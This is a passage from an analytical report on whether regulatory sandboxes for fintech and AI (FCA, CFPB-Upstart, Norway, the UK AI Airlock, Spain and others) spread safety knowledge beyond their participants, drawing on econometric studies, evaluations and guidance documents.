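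Singapore also turned the experience into a testing guide for people who had not taken part. The organisers released the draft *Starter Kit* for public comment at the same time as the lessons. It covers four risks of applications built on language models: hallucinations, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and attacks through malicious instructions. Developers can start from these tests without first reading the individual cases and working out what they have in common.

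The pilot was only partly a regulatory sandbox. A public authority temporarily helped selected organisations test their products, but that authority mainly regulates telecommunications and media, and it did not supervise the hospitals and banks in the pilot as a medical or financial regulator would. Participants got help with testing but no regulator's view on whether their product could go on the market. The pilot is therefore better evidence about how to organise and share technical tests than about what happens when the organisation receiving the results can also block a product. In July 2025, the organisers made it a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

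## Statistical studies and official reviews of financial sandboxes

A technical test can show how one product fails, but finding out whether other firms build safer products as a result requires comparing many firms over several years. Economists have done this mainly for the FCA's sandbox, the oldest one. It had accepted 172 applications by the end of 2023, according to the FCA's ten-year review of its innovation services. The two main studies measure fundraising, company growth and the number of new start-ups, but not harm to customers.

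### Participants and their investors

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, examined whether entering the FCA's sandbox helps a start-up raise money, using records of investment deals from 2014 to mid-2019. The FCA had admitted 118 firms by then, 56 of which were start-ups with complete enough records to study.

The FCA picks firms that it considers innovative, and such firms might raise more money anyway. The researchers used two comparisons to reduce this problem. The first compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that would join later, which was possible because the FCA admitted participants in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. The second matched 54 participants with 158 firms that never joined but were similar in age, industry, location, stage of business and the sex of their chief executive. In both, the researchers looked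 at how each firm's fundraising changed over time, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between firms.

Both comparisons suggest that participants raised about 15% more money after they entered, or roughly $700,000 on an average deal. The chance that a firm raised money in any given quarter rose by about 3 percentage points, an increase of about 50% over the average of 6%.

The 50% figure is easier to interpret than the 15%. Most firms raised nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms. This makes the 15% depend partly on whether they count in dollars or in millions of dollars. They found a similar effect with a method that doesn't need this adjustment. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports that entering the sandbox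 improved firms' chances of survival and increased patenting.

The researchers think the sandbox reassures investors who know little about a firm, and makes regulation cheaper and more predictable for the firm. Several of their results fit this explanation. Funding rose most for young and small firms, which investors find hard to judge. Deals attracted about 30% more new investors, and a larger share of these came from the United States. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance gained less, presumably because they needed a case officer's advice less.

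Cornelli and colleagues did not measure spillovers. They assumed that the money one firm raises has no effect on what another raises. If the sandbox also helped firms outside it find investors, the comparison firms would have gained too, and the study would underestimate the benefit to participants.

### New start-ups in the same industries

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, did look for spillovers. They also tested whether participants benefited, and reached a different answer. They paired 38 participants with 38 start-ups from the same industry and founding year that never joined. Participants raised money in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 12.8% for the other firms. But participants did no better after entering than before, so the researchers conclude that the FCA mostly selects stronger firms and does little to speed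 them up.

A sample of 38 firms is too small to settle this apparent contradiction with the earlier study. The chance of raising money fell by an estimated 1.4 percentage points after entry, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. The 3-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found is well inside that range, but a 50% increase is outside it. These participants raised money in about 20% of quarters before they entered, so a 50% increase would be about 10 points.

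To measure spillovers, Hellmann and colleagues counted new high-growth start-ups in 23 industries each quarter from 2015 to 2020, excluding sandbox participants. They then checked whether an industry gained more start-ups than other industries after one of its firms entered the sandbox. They made the same comparison across 18 industries for start-ups that raised money.

Two quarters after a firm entered the sandbox, its industry gained about 10% more new start-ups than expected. Four quarters after, about 4% more start-ups raised money. The researchers found no significant increase in the quarters before entry, which makes it less likely that the FCA was choosing firms from industries that were already booming. Their abstract refers to "more money being raised", but the researchers counted the firms that raised money, not the amount raised.

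The study tests nine quarters for each of two outcomes, and with that many tests, some increases could appear by chance. Only 3 of the 18 results are statistically significant, even at the loosest of the usual thresholds. The rise in new start-ups after two quarters is probably too strong to be due to chance, but the rise in fundraising could be.

The industry categories are also broad. In one of the study's samples, 20 of 46 participants belonged to general categories for computer programming or other IT services, so a new video games studio could count as a spillover from a payment firm's test.

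Hellmann and colleagues suggest that outsiders imitate solutions the FCA has already accepted. Their example is Britain's first regulated crowdfunding platform for company shares, which agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same approach. This would transfer knowledge of how to interpret the law, and perhaps of how to protect inexperienced investors. But the study does not show that any new start-up copied such a solution, or that the quizzes prevented losses.

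### What the official reviews counted

In its 2017 review of the sandbox's first year, the FCA counted 146 applications, 50 acceptances and 41 firms that had tested or were testing a product. About 90% of the firms in the first group that finished testing were heading for a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment. On consumer protection, the FCA reported the precautions taken rather than any measure of harm. Every test had followed the FCA's standard safeguards, and one firm had used its exit plan because too few customers signed up.

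The review contains some safety knowledge. Several firms tested sending money abroad by converting it into a digital currency and back. One firm sent pounds to South Africa in under an hour, at better rates than any competitor it checked. But the FCA found that swings in the currency's value, uncertain timing and a shortage of exchanges held the tests back. It also made many of the firms guarantee full refunds if money went missing. A competitor could use this list of risks and copy the refund guarantee, but would not learn how often money went missing.

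The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) covers the sandbox and the regulator's other help for innovators. It reports that supported firms got authorisation about 40% faster, although for sandbox firms the figure excludes the weeks of help they received before applying. About 76% of the 24 firms in the first group were still active two years later, compared with 57% of the applicants the FCA had turned down.

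The FCA had reasons for rejecting those firms, so they may have been weaker from the start. The sample is also only 24 firms, so the 95% confidence interval for the survival rate runs from roughly 55% to 90%, which includes the rate for rejected applicants. The FCA acknowledges that it could not tell how supported firms would have done without its help.

The 2019 evaluation also gives examples of imitation. Blink tested flight insurance that let travellers book a new ticket on their phones as soon as an airline cancelled their flight, and established insurers later launched similar products. The FCA does not claim that the sandbox caused this. Even if the sandbox did, those insurers may have copied the product without learning anything about its risks.

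One test shows that firms can properly measure a product's effects on customers in a sandbox. HSBC and Pariti, a start-up, tried an app with automatic saving rules, and the FCA's behavioural economics unit helped them plan a test large enough to give reliable results. Customers who used the rules saved about 20% more than similar customers outside the trial. The FCA could have measured a harm in the same way, such as how many users went overdrawn because the app moved too much money into savings.

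In 2019 the FCA wrote that it might start to monitor complaints, breaches of its conduct rules and business failures among the firms it had supported. Its recent publications on the sandbox do not include these figures. *Theme 4*, the FCA's page of performance figures for 2025/26, gives the number of applications, acceptance rates and the reasons for refusals. Applications to the sandbox nearly tripled to 142. The FCA's report on 2025 lists the legal questions that firms commonly ask. In the same report, the FCA announces that it will test more firms in groups working on the same theme, to build comparable evidence on how proposed policies work in practice.

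Reviews of sandboxes in other countries provide less measurable evidence. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) identified 73 sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions. It gathers lessons and case studies but does not compare participants with similar firms outside the sandboxes. Most of the sandboxes were also too new for a study of long-term effects. According to the World Bank's *Four years and counting*, more than half began in 2018 or 2019, and another fifth in the first half of 2020.

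CGAP's *Do regulatory sandboxes impact financial inclusion*, an earlier article from a research group that promotes access to finance, called evidence of impact scarce. It used public information on nearly 100 participating firms to form a hypothesis about sandboxes' effects, not to test one. Dardykina (2025), in *Is There Enough Sand in the Sandbox?*, still sees no genuine effort to evaluate whether sandboxes work. That judgment is harsh on the two British studies, but fair if "working" includes protecting customers.

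| Study or review | What it counted | Comparison group | Effect on non-participants | Harm to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelli and colleagues | Money raised; later also survival and patents | Later participants; similar firms that never joined | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hellmann and colleagues | Company size, money raised, new start-ups | Similar firms that never joined; other industries | More new start-ups; more start-ups raising money | Not measured |
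| FCA, 2017 | Tests, launches, investment, safeguards | None | Not measured | Not counted |
| FCA, 2019 | Authorisation times, survival, investment | Rejected or ordinary applicants, for some figures | Examples of imitation | Not counted |

### Why funding is a poor guide to safety

The FCA lists the 50% and 15% figures among the key statistics in its ten-year review, attributing them to "an independent study". They are reasonable evidence that the sandbox helps firms raise money, but funding could rise in the same way even if every safety finding stayed private.

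One reason is selection. Comparing a firm with its own past controls for permanent differences between firms, but not for differences in timing. The FCA admits firms that are ready to test a product, and a firm at that stage is often ready to look for investors too. Admission could also attract investors by itself, before the firm has learned anything in the sandbox. Finally, advice from the FCA makes a product less likely to turn out to be illegal, which makes the firm a better investment whether or not the product is safe.

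The timing of the extra money also suggests that investors were not responding to test results. Cornelli and colleagues found that funding rose in the first quarter after entry and that the effect was strongest in the first two quarters. Since an FCA test normally lasts six months, much of the money arrived before the firm had finished its test. The new start-ups that Hellmann and colleagues counted also appeared too soon to have learned from most exit reports. The FCA's confidentiality duties would usually have prevented it from sharing those reports with them.

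A good safety test might reduce funding. If a regulator publicly reports a dangerous fault in a firm's product, investors may abandon that firm and any rivals with the same problem. This would look like a failure in a study of fundraising, although customers would be safer.

### A study that could detect transfer

To detect transfer, researchers would have to measure harm among firms that never joined the sandbox, before and after the regulator published a finding. They would also need to compare those firms with similar ones to which the finding did not apply. If harm is hard to measure, they could measure compliance with a protective rule instead.

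The FCA's 2017 findings on digital currencies would have suited such a study. Suppose, using invented figures, that lost transfers at digital-currency firms outside the sandbox fell from 6 to 3 per 10,000 after publication, while those at ordinary money-transfer firms fell from 4 to 3. The ordinary firms improved by 1 without any new information about digital currencies, so the study would subtract 1 from the digital-currency firms' improvement of 3. The estimated effect of publication would be 2 fewer lost transfers per 10,000.

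The comparison group matters because new EU payment rules took effect in January 2018, three months after the FCA published its review. In a simple before-and-after study, the effects of those rules would be mistaken for effects of the review. Even with a comparison group, the estimate would be biased if the rules affected one group of firms more than the other.

Researchers would need about 300,000 transfers from each group, both before and after publication, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. They would need more if a few firms caused most of the losses. No sandbox test is that big, so the data would have to come from reports that regulators collect from a whole industry.

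Complaints would be a risky measure of harm, because customers who hear about a danger may complain more. Counting transfers that never arrived would avoid this problem. The researchers should also check whether firms adopted the published remedy, a refund guarantee. A guarantee protects customers even if the number of lost transfers stays the same, so the study should measure how much money customers got back as well.

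This design would miss lessons that the regulator passed on in private conversations with firms, but it would still be much more informative about safety than a study of fundraising.

### Upstart's fair-lending test

A US regulator did publish a finding about a possible harm to customers of Upstart, an online lender whose AI model considers applicants' education and employment as well as their credit history. Education can act as a proxy for race, for example if the model penalises graduates of colleges where most students are Black.

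In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, sent Upstart a "no-action letter". In it, CFPB staff said they did not currently intend to take action against the company over its model under the law against discrimination in lending. In return, Upstart agreed to test the model and share the results. The arrangement was similar to a sandbox, though the CFPB did not call it one.

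The CFPB published the results in August 2019. Upstart had compared its model with a hypothetical one that used traditional credit data and no machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. Approvals were 23% to 29% higher in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. The CFPB reported no disparities for minority, female or older applicants that required further analysis under the test plan.

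Upstart produced these figures itself, and the CFPB did not publish the underlying data or the model, so outsiders could not repeat the analysis. For *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, requested quotes from Upstart for a hypothetical borrower, changing only the university. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the method, and a test with one hypothetical borrower cannot show how the model treats applicants in general.

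Both sets of results could be correct, because they measure different things. The CFPB's figures compare two models, and a new model can benefit every group while widening the gap between groups. For example, if a new model raised the approval rate from 40% to 50% for white applicants and from 24% to 30% for Black applicants, approvals would rise by a quarter in both groups, but the gap would grow from 16 points to 20.

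In December 2020, Upstart and its critics agreed to have a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, independently examine Upstart's lending model. In 2021 the firm reported that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. The firm then looked for a version that would reduce the gap, but it and Upstart never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up for a fairer result.

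The CFPB had issued a second three-year letter in November 2020. In 2022 Upstart wanted to add new variables to its model without waiting for the CFPB to review them, so it asked to end the arrangement early. The CFPB agreed in June, and a few months later it scrapped the policy under which it issued such letters. Other lenders can still copy the test, preferably with a direct comparison between groups added. The 2019 figures are less useful to them because they describe a model that Upstart later changed.

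## Interviews and surveys: who learned from the sandboxes

Asking people can reveal what they learned from a sandbox, which counting new start-ups cannot. Evaluators have interviewed participants, officials and advisers in several countries, and the participants nearly always report that they learned a lot. There is much less evidence about everyone else, and most of it comes from a 2023 evaluation of Norway's AI sandbox.

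### Norway's sandbox after ten projects

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, hired the consultancy Agenda Kaupang to find out whether its sandbox was having the intended effect. *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen, 2023) draws on 25 interviews or conversations: 2 with Datatilsynet's staff, 6 with participants, 4 with ministries that had helped to fund the sandbox, and 13 with outside experts and representatives of other organisations. The evaluators also read project documents and had a technical expert and a legal expert review the final reports. Ten projects had finished by then.

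All the participants said they had benefited. Most had arrived with a specific question and left with an answer they could use. One, from a large organisation, thought its ambitious project had achieved 80% to 90% of its aims. Several liked having officials who challenged their assumptions. One team had to explain to caseworkers and members of the public exactly what its technology did. It found this a wake-up call and used what it learned to move on to a prototype. Another learned which technical design would keep its own responsibilities under data protection law manageable.

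Some participants thought that private lawyers could have made part of the same assessments. But they gave more weight to the regulator's view, and one was unsure whether it would have taken the legal risk without the regulator's input. The evaluators concluded that participants were unlikely to have gained as much in any other way. That conclusion depends on the opinions of people who had received free help, because the evaluators did not compare participants with similar organisations that did not get it.

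The experts outside the sandbox were less satisfied. Several said the results reached too few people, mainly what they called "the congregation", meaning people who already follow Datatilsynet and care about privacy. One expert who worked on related subjects and kept up with the regulator's activities had still not seen enough of the results. Others thought the sandbox was missing university researchers, IT students and large technology companies. Some companies avoid using personal data because they consider it too risky, so they have little reason to seek advice on doing so lawfully. Even some of the ministry officials, who were mostly pleased with the sandbox, questioned how useful its results were to anyone but the participants.

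Datatilsynet had worked hard to attract an audience. Its sandbox newsletter grew from 115 recipients in August 2021 to 591 in March 2023. Podcast episodes mostly drew between 600 and 800 listeners. About 50 people came to an event on AI in the public sector in February 2023, and another 250 watched online. These numbers are respectable for a specialist subject in a small country, but they don't measure how many people learned from the material. Only 5 of the 22 newsletters mentioned a project report in the subject line. Most of the others advertised events or application deadlines, so some subscribers may only have wanted to apply.

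The podcast's audience did not grow as the newsletter's did. The first three episodes of the sandbox series, from 2021, had between 811 and 942 listeners, while the episodes from 2022 had between 669 and 770. The older episodes have been available for longer, so this may not be a real decline. Datatilsynet could say little about who its audience was because it rarely analysed how people used its website.

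The sandbox's staff told the evaluators that without wide publicity, the sandbox would amount to free consultancy for a few organisations.

### Reports that were too shallow for some and too narrow for others

Datatilsynet's staff wanted the final reports to record conclusions that others could use, especially people who already knew something about AI. The technical expert who reviewed the reports found their quality very uneven. Some reports gave developers solid advice on what to consider when building a system, while others described the issues only superficially.

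The legal expert noticed that the reports seldom cited earlier decisions or guidance from other data protection authorities. This matters to outsiders because they cannot ask the case officer how firm a conclusion is. A company's lawyer who reads that a use of data is probably lawful needs to know whether regulators across Europe agree or whether one office in Oslo has reached that conclusion for the first time.

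Some of the outside experts also complained that the projects were too narrow. They cited a project on predicting heart disease, which they considered very technical and hard for non-specialists to follow. A developer of heart software might well have wanted more technical detail in the same report. Stenstadvold and colleagues suggested writing reports at two levels, one for a general audience and one that developers could apply to their own work.

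More detail would have required more technical knowledge inside the regulator. Several participants said the legal side had dominated and they would have liked more help with the technology. Datatilsynet's staff agreed, saying they sometimes assumed a project could go no further until the law was clear, and so overlooked technical solutions to the same problem. When a project had strong technical expertise, the participants had brought it. This helps explain why so many of the published lessons concern the law rather than how often a product fails.

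The regulator, Datatilsynet, also learned. Staff said that everyone there now knew much more about AI, including colleagues who had not worked on a sandbox project, and that they felt able to speak with authority about products such as ChatGPT. Outsiders may benefit from this when they ask Datatilsynet for advice or when it inspects them. The evaluators gave less attention to such effects because Datatilsynet was examining them internally.

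### What Norway did with the advice

The evaluators made a long list of recommendations. Those most relevant to non-participants were to:

- demand more depth in final reports, and test drafts on the people who are supposed to use them;
- publish more reports that combine the lessons of several projects;
- create a register of issues that come up repeatedly, so that a reader can find every project that dealt with, say, anonymisation;
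- measure the effects of publicity as well as the amount of it;
- approach universities, technology companies and business networks directly;
- choose more projects for their likely value to others.

Datatilsynet has since followed some of this advice, at least in part. The evaluators wanted it to work more closely with other public bodies and to consider concentrating on particular subjects. Its later joint sandbox with the financial regulator did both, though the evaluation may not have prompted this. A bank can compare the resulting reports on data sharing more easily than the earlier ones, which covered a mixture of schools, hospitals and cameras.

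There is less sign of progress on combining lessons from different projects. Datatilsynet's general report on being open about AI, which draws on three projects and includes a checklist, came out in January 2023, while the evaluators were still working. Several interviewees praised this kind of report and wanted more, but three years later it was still the only such report on Datatilsynet's sandbox list. The newer reports on data sharing are about the law, so they do not add the technical depth developers had asked for.

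### The AI Airlock's participants ask for guidance

The MHRA hired outside evaluators for both completed phases of the AI Airlock. A University of Nottingham team led by Carl Macrae followed the pilot as it ran and gave the MHRA regular feedback. According to the MHRA, the team held 29 interview sessions with 25 people. It spoke to two members of each participating organisation near the end of the planning stage and again near the end of the pilot. It also interviewed the Airlock's staff, members of its oversight committees, people from the bodies that certify devices, and experts who had attended workshops. The evaluators sat in on meetings and studied documents and feedback forms.

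Participants said that they understood the gaps in regulation better and now tested safety more systematically. They also gained publicity and credibility. The change in safety testing goes beyond the mainly legal benefits that Norwegian participants described, as one would expect from a sandbox that ran technical tests.

However, the firms would have expected to do similar testing eventually. One participant called it "something we need to do anyway" and said the Airlock had given them a focus for it. If the others were in the same position, the Airlock made their products safer earlier, but perhaps didn't change how safe they eventually became. It could still have a large effect on outsiders, because a company that tests its product alone has little reason to publish the results.

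The evaluators saw a tension between working on a few specific products and producing lessons that apply widely. People involved in the pilot wanted results general enough for others to use but detailed enough to move the field forward. One participant complained that regulators often just "paraphrase law in all their guidance", which is safe for the regulator but leaves the grey areas unresolved.

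Guidance based on Tarnside's heart finding could be both general and detailed. A regulator could tell developers to collect messages from older patients who had a heart attack but did not mention chest pain, and to report how many their tool puts in the routine queue. Any developer with access to such messages could run this test.

People widely agreed that the Airlock's main product should be practical, public guidance. They also wanted the MHRA to share its testing methods so that others could build on them. Some suggested that future participants should all work on one technology or on closely related problems, to make it easier to see what their cases had in common. The MHRA moved in this direction in the second phase by organising seven products around three regulatory problems.

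Woodnewton, a research agency, evaluated that phase using interviews, observation and a survey. The MHRA's summary reports strong satisfaction with how the Airlock worked, but does not give the number of people interviewed or surveyed. Participants valued what they had learned and the clarity they had gained about their own products. Some found the workshops too theoretical, or dominated by people who knew the regulations well. As in Norway, people wanted the regulator to have more technical expertise. They also wanted more contact with other participants and innovators, which would give lessons another way to spread.

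Their most consistent concern was that the Airlock had not yet led to clearer guidance and policy for the whole sector. They remained supportive but thought its long-term credibility would depend on its doing so. One said that "the real value will come" once the lessons had become guidance and regulation.

Two evaluators, about a year apart, heard much the same request. This is only mild evidence of failure, since regulators need time to write guidance and the MHRA had published its pilot report only a few months before the second phase ended. The MHRA accepted the criticism and described turning sandbox findings into lasting regulatory change as one of the defining challenges of the third phase. The request is still informative about transfer, because even the people who made it, who had seen the evidence first-hand, did not think case studies and recommendations would be enough for the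 rest of the sector.

### Smaller pilots in Sweden, Germany and the UK

Swedish public agencies tried out an AI sandbox among themselves before the country had an official one. eSam's *AI-regulatorisk sandlåda* (2026), written by the agencies' own cooperation programme, describes four rounds, each with a different AI system. One system was meant to help jobseekers find new occupations that suited their skills, and another to support tax crime investigations. Lawyers, developers and managers met for six to ten half-days per round to work through what the AI Act would require. They treated the questions as hypothetical and left out data protection, cybersecurity and Swedish law.

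The participants said that they had learned a lot and that their projects had kept moving when difficult questions might otherwise have stopped them. eSam judged that the pilot had largely met its goals. These are the agencies' assessments of their own work, so the material they produced for others is more useful evidence. They published a list of questions for analysing an AI system, and templates for the technical documentation and user instructions that the Act requires for high-risk systems. An agency that did not take part can fill in a template without first working out the general lesson.

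Some of the legal findings are also easy to reuse. For instance, an agency that buys an ordinary transcription program and builds it into a high-risk system would have to show that the program meets the strict requirements for such systems, but the supplier might be unable or unwilling to provide the needed information about its training data. Any public body can check for this problem before it signs a contract.

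The Swedish pilot also spread knowledge by letting other public agencies take part. The National Archives joined in the second round, the Social Insurance Agency in the third and the telecoms regulator in the fourth. A government inquiry had proposed that the telecoms regulator set up Sweden's official AI sandbox, and one of the regulator's lawyers described taking part as a crash course with lessons for that task. This is probably an effective way to teach a few agencies, but it would be impractical for hundreds of companies.

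A German pilot had more difficulty producing anything that other companies could use. In 2025 the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), the federal data protection commissioner and Hesse's state digital ministry simulated an AI Act sandbox with two medical device companies. The agency's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*, published in April 2026, reports that there was no technical testing because both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data it could lawfully use. The pilot focused on how the AI Act overlaps with the laws on medical devices and data protection.

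Confidentiality was particularly important to the two companies. The final report does not describe either product, so it can teach another manufacturer how to run a sandbox but not how a medical device might cause harm. It recommends that authorities publish what they learn in general terms and attach a publishable summary to every exit report. It also proposes admitting a company only if its legal problem matters to others in the market and a lawyer could not simply resolve it.

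The German officials left open what a regulator should do when it has learned something from one company's confidential data and then advises a competitor. Using the knowledge may give away the first company's advantage, but withholding it may let the competitor repeat a mistake. If that mistake is a safety fault, patients or customers would be the ones harmed. The Bundesnetzagentur expects sandboxes to face this problem especially when they have to produce information for the public.

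The UK's digital regulators tried to share answers more directly. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the FCA, the ICO, the competition authority and communications regulator Ofcom. For a year from April 2024, its AI and Digital Hub gave free, informal advice to innovators whose questions concerned at least two of these regulators. The Hub was an advice service rather than a full sandbox, but it selected a few organisations for help and promised benefits to the rest. The DRCF planned to publish its answers as case studies so that later innovators could check these for a solution before applying.

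Whittaker's *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI*, a law firm's summary of the DRCF's findings, reports that the hub received 30 applications, gave full answers to 9 organisations and partial help to 11, and published 8 anonymised case studies. Most of the case studies covered legal topics, such as financial advertising and checking users' ages, but one dealt with how defects in another company's software affect a firm's resilience.

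The innovators reported that they understood the rules better, felt more confident and saved time and money. One applicant said that "you almost gained a competitive edge" from the process. This suggests that rivals may not be able to learn as much from the case studies, although the service was meant to help everyone. The DRCF could test this by counting the firms that found their answer online and never needed to apply.

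The DRCF's next service opened in October 2025 and starts from a shared subject instead of individual applications. The first subject was agentic AI, meaning systems that can make decisions and take actions without a person prompting each one. The DRCF invited written contributions and held group sessions. More firms can take part in such discussions, but they may reveal less about their products in front of competitors.

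### How far to trust the interviews

Regulators paid for the Norwegian evaluation and both Airlock evaluations, and the Swedish and German reports came from bodies involved in the pilots. Evaluators who want more work have a reason to soften their criticism. Participants do too, since the regulator that helped them may later inspect them or influence whether they can sell their product. The Airlock interviewers promised anonymity, but only four companies completed the pilot, so a participant might reasonably have expected the MHRA to guess who had said what.

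These pressures make praise less convincing and criticism more so. Datatilsynet paid for a report that found the regulator's lessons mostly reached people already following its work, and the MHRA published repeated calls for clearer guidance. Neither regulator had an obvious interest in exaggerating these problems. Still, the MHRA summarised both Airlock evaluations in its own reports, so it decided what to emphasise.

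The choice of interviewees matters even more. Everyone the Nottingham team interviewed had some role in the Airlock, so they could describe what outsiders might need but not whether outsiders had used anything. In Norway, just over half of the interviews were with outside experts and other organisations, but the questions for this group were written for people who already knew the sandbox. These interviewees were therefore more likely than the average developer to have come across its results. If even they had seen too little of the results, the sandbox probably reached a smaller share of developers in general. But many were giving their impression of what other people knew, and several admitted that they did not have a full overview.

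Stenstadvold and colleagues acknowledged that effects on non-participants were hard to measure. Only one of their interviewees came from an organisation that could have joined the sandbox but had not. Yet Datatilsynet had the names of about 50 unsuccessful applicants from the first four rounds. These organisations had AI projects and questions about data protection, so they had good reason to read the reports. The evaluators could have asked them whether they had read any, which ones, and what they had changed as a result.

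Timing also limits what the Norwegian findings can show. The sandbox had been operating for only about two years, and several reports were new or not yet published. A developer who read one in early 2023 would hardly have had time to use it in building a product. The evaluation is good evidence that the results were reaching too few people then, but weak evidence of how many people use them now.

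Some of these evaluations can fairly be defended as attempts to improve young schemes rather than prove that they worked. The Nottingham study was designed to give the MHRA feedback during the pilot, and the Swedish and German projects explored how to run a sandbox at all. This defence fits Norway less well, because the evaluators there described their main purpose as a kind of effect evaluation and asked whether the sandbox had produced results that would not have happened without it. They had no comparison group and no measurements from before the sandbox opened, so they could collect opinions on that question but could not settle it.

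Improving a sandbox also requires evidence from outsiders. Participants cannot tell a regulator where readers of its reports get stuck, because they learned the same things in workshops.

Such evidence would not be expensive to collect. Suppose one in ten developers outside a sandbox had changed a product because of something the sandbox published. A random sample of 30 outside developers would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them, who could then explain in an interview what had changed and why.

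## From sandbox to guidance and law: tracing the path

Participants in the AI Airlock told its evaluators that they were waiting for guidance. Anyone can look up whether a sandbox has led to any, because exit reports, guidance and laws all carry dates. But a regulator that runs a sandbox on a subject usually plans to publish something on that subject anyway, so a later document proves little by itself. To conclude that the sandbox changed general guidance, one would want three things to be true:

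- the guidance contains something that the text of the law does not;
- that content first appears in the records of the sandbox, not in an older document;
- the regulator tells non-participants to follow it, or the law requires them to.

If guidance told developers to test triage software on the kind of heart attack messages that Tarnside's model misplaced, the sandbox would be the likely source, provided that Tarnside's exit report was the first document to describe the problem. No law is that detailed. Advice to use "representative" data could not be traced to the sandbox in this way, because the AI Act already requires such data.

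The test misses anything that officials learned in conversation and never wrote down, and it wrongly attributes to the sandbox ideas that somebody else had earlier but did not publish. It also does not distinguish knowledge about how to interpret the law from knowledge about safety, so each case below needs a separate check of which kind reached outsiders.

### Spain wrote its guides before the tests

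When Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation invited applications to its sandbox in December 2024, it promised that the sandbox would lead to published guides based on "evidence and experimentation" (*The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service launches the first call*, 2024). The guides would help companies meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and the ministry hoped they would later influence European standards.

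The ministry selected 12 systems, and 11 completed the programme. Its announcement of the closing event, *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), gives no reason why the twelfth did not. It counts 44 applications, while Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, counts 41, perhaps because a few never reached the evaluation stage.

AESIA published 16 guides on 16 December 2025. Two introduce the Act, thirteen cover requirements such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight, and one is a checklist. AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025) presents them all as the result of the sandbox. However, according to the practical guide that introduces the technical ones (AESIA, 2025), officials had written earlier versions before the project started, to explain the Act to the participants. Participants, technical advisers,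 likely supervisory authorities and 40 outside experts then worked on the published versions. The general introduction to the Act (AESIA, 2025) credits the same contributors.

The officials seem to have devised the examples in the practical guide themselves. AESIA describes all five as hypothetical: cameras that record when employees arrive and leave, a program that recommends staff for promotion, another that decides who gets social benefits, an insulin pump that sets its own dose, and software that estimates whether a complaint to the police is false. The same five appear in the other guides and in the material that participants received during the sandbox.

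AESIA's practical guide still adds to the law by applying the Act's general definition of a "substantial modification" of an AI system to the police software. If the police started using the software to judge statements by people under investigation, or fed it posts from social networks, that could be a substantial modification. Any developer can use this advice, although nobody has to follow it.

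All of this knowledge is about how to interpret the law. Safety knowledge is much harder to find, although participants produced some. AESIA reports that they tested their systems' robustness, sensitivity, demographic bias and error rates, but the practical guide contains none of the results. The guide explains that a patient's death caused by the insulin pump failing would be a serious incident, but it does not help a manufacturer estimate how often a pump might choose the wrong dose, or for which patients. The technical guides are unlikely to contain many findings about real products either, because the examples throughout the series are hypothetical.

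Participants probably influenced which points the guides explain. The practical guide is meant to clear up some of the doubts that came up most often during the sandbox. AESIA says officials decided to publish the series after seeing that it helped participating companies prepare for the Act and improve their own quality and safety systems. So the sandbox tested the guides as well as the AI systems, which is useful because a regulator otherwise finds out only after publication whether companies can follow its advice. A reader would have to compare the earlier drafts with the published versions to see what the participants changed, but the drafts do not appear to be public.

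The timing also limited what the guides could contain. The sandbox began in April 2025, and its final stage checked whether each system complied with the Act. The guides came out six months before the closing event on 12 June 2026, so later results would have to go into a new edition. AESIA has promised regular updates.

Spain was also supposed to publish a report of the sandbox's conclusions, but it appears not to have done so by early December 2026. The Ministry for Digital Transformation does not mention a report in its account of the closing event. It says AESIA will promote the guides and good practices and open new sandboxes under an AI bill that the government approved in May.

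### Planned changes to medical software

Two recommendations from the UK's AI Airlock are specific enough to trace through later documents. One concerns software that changes after it goes on sale.

Tarnside changed its model twice during a six-month trial, and would probably want to keep changing it. Reassessing the whole product after every update would be slow, but an unchecked update could introduce a new fault. A predetermined change control plan is a compromise. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, the evidence it will collect for each, the results needed to go ahead, and how it would return to the old version. Once a certifier has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a full reassessment each time.

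NHS England drafted such a plan in the Airlock's second phase for Safe Summarisation, its tool for summarising hospital stays. As the MHRA describes it, the plan covers changes to the tool's instructions, its reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring itself. A change may go ahead only if the new version meets every threshold on the measures used to track the tool in daily use, such as its rate of hallucinations.

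DeepX Health, which works on AI for dermatology, pointed out that a hospital might stop asking clinicians to confirm the software's results. The model would be the same, but the risk to patients could be much higher. The Airlock therefore concluded that the type of technical change alone doesn't show how significant a change is.

In its June 2026 report, the MHRA recommended legal provisions for change control plans, guidance on what the plans should contain, and a clearer definition of a significant change. By then, draft regulations already included such provisions, but only for products that an approved body, a private organisation that certifies devices, has to check. Manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices and of most laboratory tests certify their own products, so they have nobody to approve a plan in advance. One of these manufacturers is Panakeia, whose improved tumour software the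 Airlock used to test how to handle an update. Panakeia would still need guidance on which updates are significant.

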